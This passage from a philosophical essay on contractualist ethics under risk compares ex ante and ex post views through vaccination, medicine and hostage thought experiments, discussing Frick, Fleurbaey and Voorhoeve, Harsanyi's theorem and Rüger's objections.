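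The probability that at least one child will die under Vaccine 2 rises with the number of children. It is 0.1 percent with one child, about 63 percent with 1,000, and practically 100 percent with a million. For n children, the strongest ex post claim against Vaccine 2 is 8 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ), while the strongest against Vaccine 1 stays at about 2. The claim against Vaccine 2 becomes the stronger one when n reaches 288. So if we average over the possible outcomes, the ex post view implies that we should give Vaccine 2 to a group of 287 children, but switch all of them to Vaccine 1 if one more child catches the virus.

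This is awkward for the ex post theorist. Adding the 288th child doesn't change the other children's prospects, and Vaccine 2 is better for her too. On the ex post view, 288 doctors with one patient each would all be right to use Vaccine 2, but a hospital with the same 288 patients would be wrong to use it. Fried made a similar complaint about holding governments and individual drivers to different standards. Reibetanz Moreau's version of the view avoids the tipping point, but only by allowing Vaccine 2 for any number of children, since a death is never strictly certain.

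Steuwer points out that ex post views sometimes forbid a risk even when taking it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose the parents of all the children vote unanimously for Vaccine 2. A ministry that follows the ex post view has to overrule them, and every parent can ask which children it is doing this for.

If the ministry chooses Vaccine 1, it can answer that it is acting for the sake of whichever children would have died under Vaccine 2. When Ann is the only patient, giving her Vaccine 2 risks her life to spare her a disability, and nobody else benefits. When there are a million patients, we know that about 1,000 will die and that the benefit will go to other children. The mother of a child who dies may say that Vaccine 1 would have saved her daughter, and that we rejected it knowing that some families would lose a child. Vaccine 2 was also the best bet for her daughter, but she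 may think we owed her daughter more of a justification than that.

Frick can reply that her daughter was one of the people we were trying to benefit and had as good a chance as anyone else. His position seems stronger, partly because the switch at 288 children is so hard to defend. But he assumes that we owe each child a justification based on what we knew about her in particular. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think we should also consider what we would choose if we knew everything, so they reject his conclusion.

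### Ex ante Pareto and what it rules out

Frick takes the argument to establish ex ante Pareto as a principle of contractualist ethics. The children in Mass Vaccination all face the same odds, and their results are independent, but the principle requires neither condition. As long as an option gives everyone their best prospects, the principle favours it even if some people gain much more than others, and even if one person can escape harm only because another doesn't.

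Suppose Vaccine 2 worked like a lottery, killing exactly 1,000 randomly selected children. Each child's expected utility would still be 9.99, so ex ante Pareto would still favour it over Vaccine 1. Frick could still say that nobody's interests conflict beforehand. But we could no longer build the case by adding one child at a time, because each child who survived would make the next one slightly more likely to die. Someone might reasonably accept the argument for independent risks but doubt it for the lottery.

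Ex ante Pareto also causes trouble when combined with the standard assumption that an overall ranking of policies should follow expected utility theory. *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment* (Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2022) begins with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It shows that a ranking that meets both conditions must aggregate, because it must rank policies by a weighted sum of individuals' expected utilities.

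Each possible result of the lottery differs from the result of Vaccine 3 only in which 1,000 children die. If it doesn't matter morally which children they are, all these results are equally bad. Under expected utility theory, a gamble is as good as the average of its possible results, so the lottery must be exactly as good as Vaccine 3. A non-aggregative theorist ranks Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3 and must therefore rank it above the lottery too, but ex ante Pareto ranks the lottery above Vaccine 1.

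These assumptions cannot all be true. A utilitarian rejects the claim that Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3, and an ex post theorist rejects ex ante Pareto. Frick's rankings commit him to rejecting the remaining assumption, that a gamble is only as good as the average of its results. He must say that spreading a risk evenly over a million children can be better than every one of its possible outcomes. That may be defensible, since a lottery gives each child a chance of survival that the doomed children lack under Vaccine 3. But it is a substantial commitment, and easy to miss if one thinks only about Ann.

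There is also some doubt about what the principle means, because a person's prospects can depend on how we identify her. "Ann" might have a one in a thousand chance of dying while "the youngest child with the fatal gene" is certain to die, and Ann might be that child. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle is incompletely defined and considers two ways of completing it. On the "subvaluationist" reading, roughly, a policy counts as better for everyone if it is better for everyone on at least one way of identifying them. This reading is uncharitable because it turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. The "supervaluationist" reading, which the paper recommends, requires the policy to be better for everyone on every way of identifying them.

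Vaccine 2 can pass the stricter test if nothing about the children determines in advance who will die and we use only descriptions that already fit a particular child. The case is harder if it is already determined which children will die but nobody knows who they are.

### Knowing that someone will die

Frick objects mainly that the ex post view treats people who turn out to be unlucky the same as people who were doomed from the start. Under Vaccine 2, he says, "we know that someone will die". Under Vaccine 3, "there is someone whom we know will die". These claims differ, just as knowing that somebody will win a raffle differs from knowing who will win. Under Vaccine 3 we could tell a doomed girl's parents that she will die if we go ahead, whereas under Vaccine 2 we wouldn't know which parents to tell.

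An ex ante theorist has a reason to care about this. If we choose Vaccine 3 over Vaccine 2, a doomed girl loses a 99.9 percent chance of full health, and few other parents have a complaint like her parents'. With Vaccine 2, all the parents are in the same position when we make the decision.

Frick applies the contrast to public health in a companion chapter, *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, responding to Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who framed the choice between treatment and prevention as a question about identified and statistical lives. People who already have AIDS are identified, and antiretroviral drugs can save them. Prevention may save more people for the same money, but nobody can say who they will be. Rüger reads Frick as giving identified lives priority in principle and finds this one of the more troubling implications of the ex ante view.

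The vaccine case shows how strong this priority can be. Suppose Vaccine 2 failed 40 percent of the time. A child certain to die under Vaccine 3 would have a 60 percent chance of living under Vaccine 2, so her claim against Vaccine 3 would be 6. Each of the other children would have a claim of 4 against Vaccine 2. To minimise the strongest claim, we would have to choose Vaccine 2 and let about 400,000 children die instead of 1,000.

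This can't be the right choice. The simplest ex post view does only a little better, because someone loses 10 whichever vaccine we choose, so the view has to break the tie by counting the other victims. Frick needn't accept the choice as final, since he doesn't think contractualist claims are the only moral reasons. But if he has to rely on other reasons here, knowing who will die can't matter as much as his ex ante measure implies.

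Ex post theorists can also treat two cases differently when the expected number of deaths is the same. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) compares two acts. In one, you point a revolver with one round in its six chambers at a person and pull the trigger. In the other, you destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. Either way, the probability of killing someone is one in six. Zameska argues that a contractualist who must do one or the other should destroy the box.

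Contractualists think we owe justification only to actual people. If you shoot at the person in front of you to protect someone who might be in a box, and the box turns out to be empty, you have endangered her for nobody's sake. Zameska calls a position definite if we know that at least one real person occupies it and indefinite if we don't, and thinks definite positions should generally take priority.

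Zameska's distinction doesn't help with Frick's contrast. It depends on whether there is anyone to whom we owe a justification, and we know that all million children exist, so their positions are definite under every vaccine. Frick's contrast depends on whether we know which person will die. An ex post theorist can therefore accept Zameska's distinction and still regard Vaccines 2 and 3 as equally bad. Rüger also doubts that Frick's contrast matters as much as Frick thinks, and argues that Frick's own account can't always draw it when the children who will die are unidentified.

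### Whose attitude to risk counts

The argument from the single person assumes that Vaccine 2 is better for every child. In *Contractualism and risk preferences*, Tobey Scharding objects that people differ in how much risk they will accept, which puts this assumption in doubt. Scharding also makes this objection to another contractualist approach, called mutual constraint.

Suppose one girl's parents would accept at most a 1 in 2,000 risk of death to save her leg, and we treat their attitude as hers. Life with a paralysed leg then has a utility of 9.995 for her, so she does better under Vaccine 1 than under Vaccine 2. Ex ante Pareto no longer applies, because Vaccine 2 isn't better for everyone. The ex ante view still favours Vaccine 2, since her claim against it is 0.005 and the other children's claims against Vaccine 1 are 1.99. But we can't give her parents Frick's justification, that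 we did what was best for her. We have to tell them that other children had more at stake, which is a different but also good contractualist reason.

The scale also puts her at a disadvantage. If full health is 10 and death is 0 for everyone, Vaccine 1 can't be worth more than 10 to her, so her claim against Vaccine 2 can't exceed 0.01 however much she fears death. Anyone who thinks very cautious people have stronger objections than this needs another way of comparing claims.

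Scharding's solution draws on the philosopher Lara Buchak, who thinks a rational person may give bad results more weight than expected utility theory allows. Buchak measures how good each result is separately from how willing the person is to gamble. A cautious person might treat a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding the worst result as if it were 99.8 percent. Vaccine 2 would then be worth 9.98 to Ann instead of 9.99. If a paralysed leg is still worth 8, she would have to treat her 99.9 percent chance as less than 80 percent before Vaccine 1 became the better choice. So ordinary caution doesn't change Frick's verdict, though it could matter a great deal if Vaccine 2 were less reliable or the disability were milder.

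Scharding proposes permitting only levels of risk below a population's average risk preference, a view the article calls risk-preferences-adjusted contractualism. If half the parents would accept a 2 percent risk of death to save a leg and the other half would accept no more than 0.05 percent, the average is just over 1 percent. The view would then permit Vaccine 2, even though half the parents would refuse it for their own child.

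It is unclear why those parents should accept the average. They can object that other people's willingness to take risks has worsened their children's prospects, and this kind of objection led Scharding to reject a uniform threshold. If we instead set the limit according to the most cautious person, one very anxious parent could block a vaccine that almost everyone wanted, much as a single victim can block air travel on the ex post view.

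Young children raise a further difficulty because they have no settled attitude to risk. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's ideally rational guardian can stand in for them if all such guardians would make the same choice. But if rational guardians can differ in how cautious they are, there may be no single answer to which vaccine is best for Ann, even when she is the only patient. Most guardians would probably still choose Vaccine 2 when the risk is 1 in 1,000 and the alternative is a permanent disability. At a risk of 1 in 50 they might well disagree, and someone would have to decide how cautious to be on her behalf.

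## Two children losing their sight and the argument for judging by outcomes

Frick's rankings imply that a gamble can be better than each of its possible outcomes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think this is irrational. They argue against ex ante Pareto with a case in which two boys are about to lose their sight.

Adam and Bill are ten years old and see well, but both will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa helps them. She can make one of two medicines and must give both boys the same one. The egalitarian medicine leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment. Even with glasses, he won't recognise a friend across the street, and he will find newsprint hard to read. The risky medicine preserves one boy's excellent sight but leaves the other able to make out only basic shapes at a short distance. Each boy has an even chance of keeping his excellent sight. Excellent sight has utility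 1, the considerable impairment 0.8 and the severe impairment 0.65.

| | State 1 (probability 0.5) | State 2 (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian medicine | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | Adam 0.8, Bill 0.8 | 0.8 each |
| Risky medicine | Adam 1, Bill 0.65 | Adam 0.65, Bill 1 | 0.825 each |

The risky medicine gives both boys better prospects, so ex ante Pareto implies that Teresa should choose it. But suppose she knew that state 1 was actual. The risky medicine would then give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65, and Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think she should choose the egalitarian medicine for Bill's sake, because he would be worse off than Adam with the risky one. If she knew that state 2 was actual, they think she should choose it for Adam's sake. She doesn't know which state is actual, but she knows that she would choose the egalitarian medicine either way, so they conclude that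 she should choose it now.

### The Principle of Full Information

This last step rests on what they call the Principle of Full Information, which has three parts:

1. If you know that you would rightly rank two options the same way in every state that has a positive probability, rank them that way now.
2. If only one way of ranking two options guarantees that you will never choose one you would rightly disprefer with full knowledge, rank them that way.
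3. If you know that you would be indifferent between two options in every state that has a positive probability, be indifferent now.

Part 1 covers the choice between the two medicines. Part 2 covers a choice between the egalitarian medicine and one that gives Adam 1 and Bill 0.65 in state 1 but gives both boys 0.8 in state 2. If Teresa knew which state held, she would prefer the egalitarian medicine in state 1 and be indifferent in state 2, so only the other medicine could turn out to be a mistake. Part 3 covers a choice between the risky medicine and one that is certain to give Adam 1 and Bill 0.65. Either way, one boy ends up with 1 and the other with 0.65, so she should be indifferent if only their well-being matters.

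Part 1 is hard to deny. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines an omniscient adviser who shares our values and knows which state is actual. If the adviser would recommend the same option in every state, we can work out the advice and ought to take it. He also supposes that climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people in the tropics, or do the reverse, and that either result would be far worse overall than no climate change. If everyone has a good enough chance of being among the winners, nobody's expected utility falls. Someone who looks only at prospects must then call climate change harmless while admitting that it is sure to end badly.

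Teresa could defend the risky medicine by telling each boy that she did what his own guardian would have done. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that the guardians would agree only because they don't know enough. They imagine that Teresa knows a medicine will cure Adam and leave Bill with 0.65, while Bill's guardian thinks it gives Bill an even chance of being cured. The guardian's agreement wouldn't justify the medicine to Bill. They then suppose that Teresa doesn't know either but could easily find out. They think she ought to find out, and that if she doesn't, she can't plead ignorance to Bill afterwards.

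The second example is less convincing than the first. If Teresa finds out, she will choose the egalitarian medicine whatever she learns, and each boy will get 0.8. If she doesn't and chooses the risky medicine, each boy can expect 0.825. Both guardians would therefore ask her not to look, and it isn't obvious that she should refuse. Still, a decision-maker who turns down free information because she knows how she would act on it needs to justify that choice.

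Frick's *Uncertainty and Justifiability to Each Person*, written for the same volume, is a direct reply to the chapter. His view of what we owe to each person gives him an answer. Teresa would reach the same verdict in both states but for different reasons, since she would be acting for Bill in one and for Adam in the other. Before she knows the state, she can't choose the egalitarian medicine for the sake of any particular boy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve can reply that she chooses it for whichever boy would otherwise end up worse off. That seems a good enough reason, since she can know there will be such a boy without knowing which one he is.

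### Whether the argument needs extra weight for the worse off

The argument also needs the premise that the egalitarian medicine is the right choice in each state, and an ordinary comparison of claims doesn't support it. In either state, the unlucky boy loses 0.15 under the risky medicine, while the lucky boy would lose 0.2 under the egalitarian one. The strongest claim therefore favours the risky medicine even ex post. The unlucky boy's claim is stronger only if his being worse off makes his utility count for more than four thirds as much as the lucky boy's.

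Not everyone who dislikes inequality will go that far. We can ask what equal level of utility for both boys would be as good as 1 for one and 0.65 for the other. Someone indifferent to inequality will give the average, 0.825. Someone who uses the geometric mean, which penalises inequality, will give 0.806 and still prefer the risky medicine. Someone who uses the harmonic mean, which penalises inequality more heavily, will give 0.788 and prefer the egalitarian medicine.

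Changing the utilities wouldn't help. With two people and even chances, a gamble improves both people's prospects only if the winner gains more than the loser loses, so an unweighted comparison of losses will always favour it. With three children, that comparison can go against the gamble. Suppose a medicine preserves the sight of two children, picked at random, and leaves the third with a utility of 0.5. Each child's expected utility is ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 0.833, so ex ante Pareto favours this medicine over 0.8 for everyone. But the loser loses 0.3 and each winner gains only 0.2, so whichever child is unlucky, the strongest claim is against the gamble, even without extra weight. A non-aggregative theorist who accepts Part 1 therefore has to reject ex ante Pareto even if she doesn't care about equality.

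### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem helps explain why the conflict is so hard to avoid. If Teresa ranks gambles by their expected value, and it doesn't matter which boy is which, then, as with the vaccine lottery, the risky medicine must be exactly as good as either of its possible outcomes.

Ex ante Pareto favours the risky medicine over one that gives both boys 0.824 for certain, so 1 for one boy and 0.65 for the other must be better than 0.824 each. If the certain medicine gave them 0.826 instead, ex ante Pareto would favour it, so the unequal outcome must be worse than 0.826 each. Repeating the comparison with closer and closer numbers shows that the unequal outcome is as good as 0.825 each, the average, so inequality makes no difference. The same reasoning works for other distributions. If we drop the assumption that it doesn't matter who is who, different people's utilities may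 have different weights, but a person's weight still can't depend on how well off she is.

Anyone who wants to give priority to the worse off must therefore give up either ex ante Pareto or the ranking by expected value. Frick can give up the ranking, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't assume it. They need only Part 1, a dominance principle weaker than expected utility theory, so Frick has to reject dominance as well.

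Fleurbaey keeps dominance and restricts ex ante Pareto to gambles that leave everyone equally well off in each state. He finds the equal level of utility that would be as good as each possible outcome, which economists call its equally distributed equivalent, and averages these levels over the states:

value of an option = Σₛ p(s) · e(u₁(s), …, uₙ(s))

Here e is the equally distributed equivalent, such as the 0.788 above. When everyone shares the same fate, e is the utility each person gets, so the formula gives each person's expected utility.

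This solution has a serious drawback, which Fleurbaey illustrates with an example like this one. A coin toss decides how well off Ann and Bob will be under each of three options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | Ann 2, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| Option B | Ann 4.1, Bob 2 | Ann 0.1, Bob 2 |
| Option C | Ann 2.9, Bob 2.9 | Ann 0.9, Bob 0.9 |

B seems better than A, because it raises Ann's expected utility to 2.1 and doesn't affect Bob. A is better than C, because under C both of them can expect only 1.9 and they share a fate. So B should be better than C. But someone averse enough to inequality will prefer C to B whether the coin lands heads or tails, so by dominance she must prefer C. If we replace the 0.1 with a small enough number, even a slight aversion to inequality leads to this contradiction.

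Fleurbaey's formula avoids it by denying that B must be better than A. Bob's presence can then count against a gamble that is good for Ann and leaves him exactly where he was. No future risk affects the dead either, so how well past generations lived could influence which risks the living may take. Fleurbaey regards this as a problem and considers leaving the dead out, but then the ranking of two policies could depend on when we make it, which he thinks is also irrational. Someone who compares only the sizes of individual losses avoids this trap, because she prefers B to C whether the coin lands heads or tails. But she can't use Adam and Bill's case against ex ante Pareto.

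### One child and two children

The Principle of Full Information does not bear on a choice that affects only one person. If Adam were Teresa's only patient, she would prefer the risky medicine in state 1 and the safer one in state 2, so she couldn't know in advance what she would choose with full knowledge. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore do not object to following his expected utility. The same is true if several people are certain to share one fate.

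Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, argue that choices affecting one person differ morally from choices affecting many. Their later chapter, *Equality versus Priority*, develops the point with a parent who must move to either the city or a suburb. A healthy child would have a utility of 60 in the city and 70 in the suburb. A disabled child would have 39 in the city, where she could get specialist treatment, and 30 in the suburb. Otsuka and Voorhoeve suppose that one child having 60 and another 39 is as good as both having 47, and that one having 70 and another 30 is as good as both having 45.

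| Who is at risk | Value of the city | Value of the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| One child with an even chance of disability | 49.5 | 50 |
| Two children, exactly one of whom will be disabled | 47 | 45 |
| Two children, both or neither of whom will be disabled | 49.5 | 50 |

Every child has the same prospects in all three cases, yet the city is better in the second case because one child will do well at the other's expense if the family moves to the suburb. In the first case, the same child faces both the good and the bad possible futures, so her parents can tell her that they chose the suburb for her sake.

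This lets the ex post theorist answer Frick's argument from the single child. She can agree that we should do what is best for Ann when Ann is the only patient. When a second child joins Ann, one of them may end up worse off than the other, and the two then have competing claims, even if nobody's prospects have changed.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's main target is the Priority View, which Derek Parfit described. On this view, benefits matter more the worse off a person is in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. Applied to final outcomes, it requires us to give extra weight to the single child's bad future and move her to the city, against her own expected interest. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that the view is a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Porter says the view may disregard the unity of a single person's life, but that this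 isn't straightforwardly an objection to it as a view about distributive justice.

A related example poses a problem for judging by outcomes alone. *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2012) describes two boys, Albert and Bob, who both have the considerable impairment, with utility 0.8. A stranger can either do nothing or intervene to keep both boys at 0.8. In one version, only Albert's sight is at stake, and without intervention he has an even chance of rising to 1 or falling to 0.7. In the other version, without intervention, Bob has an even chance of rising to 1 and Albert has an even chance of falling to 0.7.

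Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think that for some sizes of loss the stranger may leave things alone in the first version but not in the second, where Albert bears the whole risk and Bob gets the whole chance of a gain. Yet in both versions, the boys end up with well-being levels of either 1 and 0.8 or 0.8 and 0.7. If only final well-being mattered, Part 3 would require us to treat the two gambles as equally good. To tell them apart, we have to look at the boys' prospects. Albert's expected well-being is 0.85 in the first version and 0.75 in the second, while Bob's is 0.8 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

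So two of the best-known critics of ex ante Pareto also need an ex ante consideration. They suggest that inequality in expected utility is unfair too, or that it affects the strength of people's competing claims. *Egalitarianism about expected utility* objects that their measure of life chances has the problems of average utilitarianism when population size can vary, and that it doesn't consistently respect the ideas behind it. *Risk and Unfairness* proposes instead that unfairness consists in some people being better off at the expense of others, so it depends on how their interests are related.

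### Independent risks

Adam's and Bill's outcomes are exactly opposite, which is unusual. Suppose the risky medicine instead worked independently for each boy. There would be a 25 percent chance that both kept excellent sight, and in that state Teresa would prefer the risky medicine, so Part 1 would no longer apply. With the harmonic mean, Fleurbaey's formula gives the risky medicine a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.788 = 0.806, so she should choose it.

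The same gap appears in Mass Vaccination, because there is a minute but positive probability that no child dies under Vaccine 2, in which case it is plainly better than Vaccine 1. Taken strictly, then, Part 1 has no implications for the choice, and Part 2 doesn't help, because either vaccine could turn out to be the wrong one.

Part 1 does apply to the lottery version of Vaccine 2, in which Frick can't build his case by adding one child at a time. Someone could therefore accept both arguments, and judge by prospects when risks are independent and by outcomes when the number of victims is fixed. But it would be strange if the choice between prospects and outcomes depended on whether the number of deaths is exactly 1,000 or only very likely to be close to it.

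We can't solve this by ignoring each very improbable state, because any state in which a particular set of children dies is even less probable than the state in which nobody dies, so we would end up ignoring every state. If we instead group the states and choose whatever we are practically certain we would prefer with full knowledge, then hardly anyone should buy fire insurance, since most people can be nearly certain that their house won't burn down this year.

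The deathless state is negligible because its probability is tiny compared with what is at stake in it. Judging it negligible requires weighing stakes by probabilities, as Fleurbaey's formula and the averaging version of the ex post view do. Such weighing is sensible, but it goes beyond dominance, and Frick has already rejected ranking policies by expected value. The tipping point at 288 children also comes back. The argument is therefore much stronger against ex ante Pareto as a universal principle than against Frick's verdict on his own case.

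Mahtani argued in *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify her. A defender of ex ante Pareto could therefore adopt the stricter reading instead, on which an option must be better for everyone under every description. If a gene already settles which boy the risky medicine will cure, the medicine is certain to be worse for "the boy without the gene", so the stricter principle does not favour it and the clash disappears. But according to *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, almost every policy choice involves rival descriptions, so a principle this narrow might rarely apply.

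### Equal chances as part of the outcome

Many people would think it fairer to give Adam and Bill the risky medicine than one certain to cure Adam. The economist Peter Diamond made this kind of objection to Harsanyi in 1967. It also seems to count against Part 3, since the two medicines lead to the same pattern of well-being.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's answer depends on why equal chances are fair. If they only guard against favouritism, they make no difference here, because everyone knows that Teresa is impartial. But a chance might be a good that we ought to share out equally, so that an unequal result is less unfair when everyone had the same chance of doing well. In that case, we should include the chances in our description of the outcome. Bill doesn't just end up with 0.65; he ends up with 0.65 after an even chance of excellent sight. Described like this, the risky medicine is better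 in both states than the one that is certain to cure Adam, and the principle agrees that Teresa should prefer it. (Real chances may contribute more to fairness than mere ignorance does.)

This reopens the choice between the risky medicine and the egalitarian one. Teresa must decide whether two considerable impairments are better or worse than a fair gamble that leaves one child cured and the other severely impaired. On the harmonic mean, inequality lowers the value of the risky medicine from 0.825 to 0.788. Equal chances would have to offset about a third of that loss for the risky medicine to be the better choice.

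It is not clear that they can. In 2022 slides on work in progress, Bardier and colleagues propose two formulas that combine the fairness of prospects with the final distribution. One lowers the value of an outcome when people's prospects were unequal, and the other gives more weight to people whose prospects were worse. Adam and Bill have equal prospects under the risky medicine, so if we apply the formulas to their utilities, neither formula changes that medicine's value. The risky medicine ranks above the one that is certain to cure Adam but still ranks below the egalitarian one. This seems right insofar as the egalitarian medicine also gives the boys equal prospects. The risky medicine gives them better prospects, but fairness doesn't obviously require that.

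An ex ante theorist could also add better prospects to the description of an outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve already allow ignorance to affect an outcome, since a boat race is more fun to watch if you don't know who will win. Perhaps the outcome also includes the fact that Teresa gave each boy the best prospects she could. Someone who thinks this matters enough can prefer the risky medicine in both states and still obey the principle. The disagreement is then about whether being given those prospects is worth anything to the boy who ends up with 0.65. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think that a chance of a good outcome adds nothing to a person's well-being once that outcome has failed to occur.

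### Consent, agency and mammograms

Adam and Bill are children in the example partly to keep their autonomy out of the argument. If they were adults who knew as much as Teresa, both would ask for the risky medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that Teresa would have to give it to them. They say that following a poorly informed preference may not promote a person's autonomy. They also say that autonomy covers only choices a person has a right to make, and the medicine belongs to Teresa.

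The first point is weak, because no patient who consents to surgery knows how it will turn out, and we still think the decision is hers. The second is better, but it applies to a private donor, not to a health ministry that buys medicine with its patients' taxes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also concede that if each man had engaged Teresa to look after his expected interests, she might well have good reason to do what both of them want.

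This matters for their real example. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on preventive care, recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties. It judged that for each woman the expected harms of testing and follow-up tests modestly outweighed the expected benefits of finding cancer early. Screening would have given every woman slightly worse prospects but prevented some early deaths.

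Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor who acts as a woman's agent shouldn't advise her to have a test that she can expect to do her more harm than good. But they think the Task Force also has a duty of justice towards the women who will end up worst off. They imagine it moving money from services that benefit every woman a little into better training or equipment, which would reduce false alarms until mammograms no longer did more expected harm than good and doctors could recommend them in good conscience. Losing the other services might still leave every woman's overall prospects slightly worse, but the Task Force might have reason to make the change for the sake of the women whose lives it would save.

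That could well be right, but Part 1 can't establish it, since whether one woman gets cancer is largely independent of whether another does. The conclusion also depends on how much priority the worst off should have. If we compare claims one by one, a single early death outweighs any number of false alarms, and we might have to screen women in their twenties as well. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve avoid this because they give the worst off only limited priority and also care about total well-being. A strictly non-aggregative theorist could adopt their principle but not this way of avoiding the implication.

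## Hostages in glass boxes and whether ignorance of identity matters

Frick's vaccination case doesn't specify whether anything determines in advance which children Vaccine 2 will fail. Rüger attacks the ex ante view with cases in which the victim's fate is settled but we don't know who she is.

### Clear boxes and opaque boxes

A villain has 26 hostages, Ann, Bob, Carl and so on to Zeta, each in a separate glass box. Zeta's box, the last in the row, has ordinary glass, and the other 25 have extra-heavy glass. You have to tell the villain where to shoot. If he shoots at the last box, the bullet will kill Zeta. If he shoots at the other 25, the heavy glass will divert the bullets, but the debris will disfigure everyone inside for life. Rüger supposes that disfigurement would lower each of the 25 from 10 to 9.5, and death would lower Zeta from 10 to 0. If you refuse to choose, the villain will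 blow up all the boxes.

When the boxes are clear, there is no uncertainty and the two views agree. Zeta has a claim of 10 and no one else has a claim above 0.5, so you should spare Zeta.

Now suppose the boxes are opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. As far as you know, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it.

| Where the villain shoots | Each hostage's expected loss | Loss of whoever suffers most |
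|---|---|---|
| The last box | 1/26 × 10 = 0.38 | 10 |
| The other 25 boxes | 25/26 × 0.5 = 0.48 | 0.5 |

Every hostage now has better prospects if the villain shoots at the last box, so ex ante Pareto requires you to let him kill whoever is in it. On the ex post view, you should still spare that person, because somebody loses 10 in each of the 26 possible arrangements.

Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should matter morally. Frick condemned Vaccine 3 on the ground that there is someone who we know will die. But that is also true here, since we know that the person in the last box, whom we could even point to, will die if the villain shoots at it.

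Frick argues for giving identified people priority because someone facing certain death has a stronger claim than someone who faces only a risk of it. Rüger replies that this doesn't help with opaque boxes, because all 26 hostages have equally strong ex ante claims. In other difficult cases, Frick lets overall well-being count as a further reason, but here it also favors preventing the 25 disfigurements. Together they add up to a loss of 12.5, which is more than the loss of 10 from one death.

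### The vaccine with lost test results

Rüger makes the same point with a variant of Vaccine 3. As before, the vaccine fails in 1,000 children with a certain genotype, and we have tested all million children for it. But the computer system broke down before we told anyone the results, so we know that exactly 1,000 children have the genotype, without knowing which ones.

Each child's expected utility under this vaccine is 9.99, as under Vaccine 2, so the ex ante view supports choosing it over Vaccine 1, which gives every child 8. If we recover the results, the children who would die under it each have a claim of 8 against it, and the view supports Vaccine 1 instead. Recovering a file would save 1,000 lives and leave 999,000 children without the use of a leg, although nothing about the vaccine or the children has changed.

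Rüger argues that learning the names shouldn't make this difference. Suppose we have two such vaccines, which almost certainly fail in different groups of 1,000 children. We have no reason to prefer either, so we pick one at random. Then we recover its test results but not the other's. Rüger thinks switching would be wrong because it would be an unnecessary second lottery that favours the children we now know about over others who are just as badly placed.

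On the ex ante view, we should switch, since the named children have claims of nearly 10 and everyone else has a tiny one. If we then recovered the results for the second vaccine and a third was available, we would have to switch again. This could continue for as long as there were new vaccines to try, and the expected number of deaths would always be 1,000. An ex ante theorist may say that each switch gives the named children a chance, which is true, but it takes the same chance away from 1,000 others.

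### Whether aggregation has come back

Rüger's most serious objection is that the ex ante view reintroduces aggregation. Suppose there are n hostages behind heavy glass. Shooting at the last box gives each hostage an expected loss of 10/(n + 1), and shooting at the others gives each an expected loss of 0.5n/(n + 1). The denominators are the same, so we only need to compare 10 with 0.5n, the same totals a utilitarian would compare. These are equal when n is 20, so with 21 hostages behind heavy glass, the ex ante view favors shooting at the last box, which kills the person inside.

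Adding hostages doesn't make anyone's disfigurement worse, so Rüger thinks the ex ante view fails to account for the separateness of persons, which was supposed to explain why the numbers don't count. With enough hostages, the same problem arises even if the disfigurement is replaced with a headache. If a headache is a loss of 0.00001, the view implies that we should kill one person to spare slightly more than a million people a headache.

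Frick describes his view as "counting the numbers without aggregating", and the description has some merit. More boxes make it less likely that Ann is in the last one, so the number of hostages affects her own prospects. An ex ante theorist can weigh Ann's risk of death against her risk of disfigurement without mentioning Bob. People do accept small risks of death for small benefits. For example, someone with a headache may well drive to a pharmacy.

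So Rüger hasn't shown that the ex ante theorist adds up different people's harms. But the theorist's justification seems weak as an answer to the person in the last box. She was already there when we decided, so her good odds reflected only our ignorance. She can say that we knew the shot would kill whoever was in that box and that the others stood to lose far less.

### The cost of finding out

Frick discusses a vaccine like Rüger's, except that an expensive test could identify the children it will fail. He thinks we may use the vaccine without testing, because we can tell each child that it is very likely to benefit her, "given justifiable limits on the resources we can be expected to expend" on learning more about her case. Rüger infers that we may also use the vaccine when no test is possible, as when the results are lost. This seems right, because our duty to find out which children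 it will fail can hardly be stronger when nobody can find out.

The appeal to cost makes sense if testing would let us treat the children differently. Suppose we could give Vaccine 1 to the doomed children and the other vaccine to everybody else. Before the test, each child's expected utility would be 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 8 = 9.998, compared with 9.99 if we gave all of them the other vaccine. Testing would therefore add 0.008 to each child's expected utility, and if it cost each child more than that, everyone would be better off in expectation without it.

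But in Mass Vaccination, all the children have to get the same vaccine. If we test them, the ex ante view requires Vaccine 1, and each child will get 8. If we don't test them, each child can expect 9.99. Every child therefore has an ex ante claim of 1.99 against testing. Similarly, if you could wipe the hostages' boxes clean with a cloth, every hostage would have reason to ask you not to. The ex ante view therefore does favor ignorance in these cases, even when finding out who is who is free.

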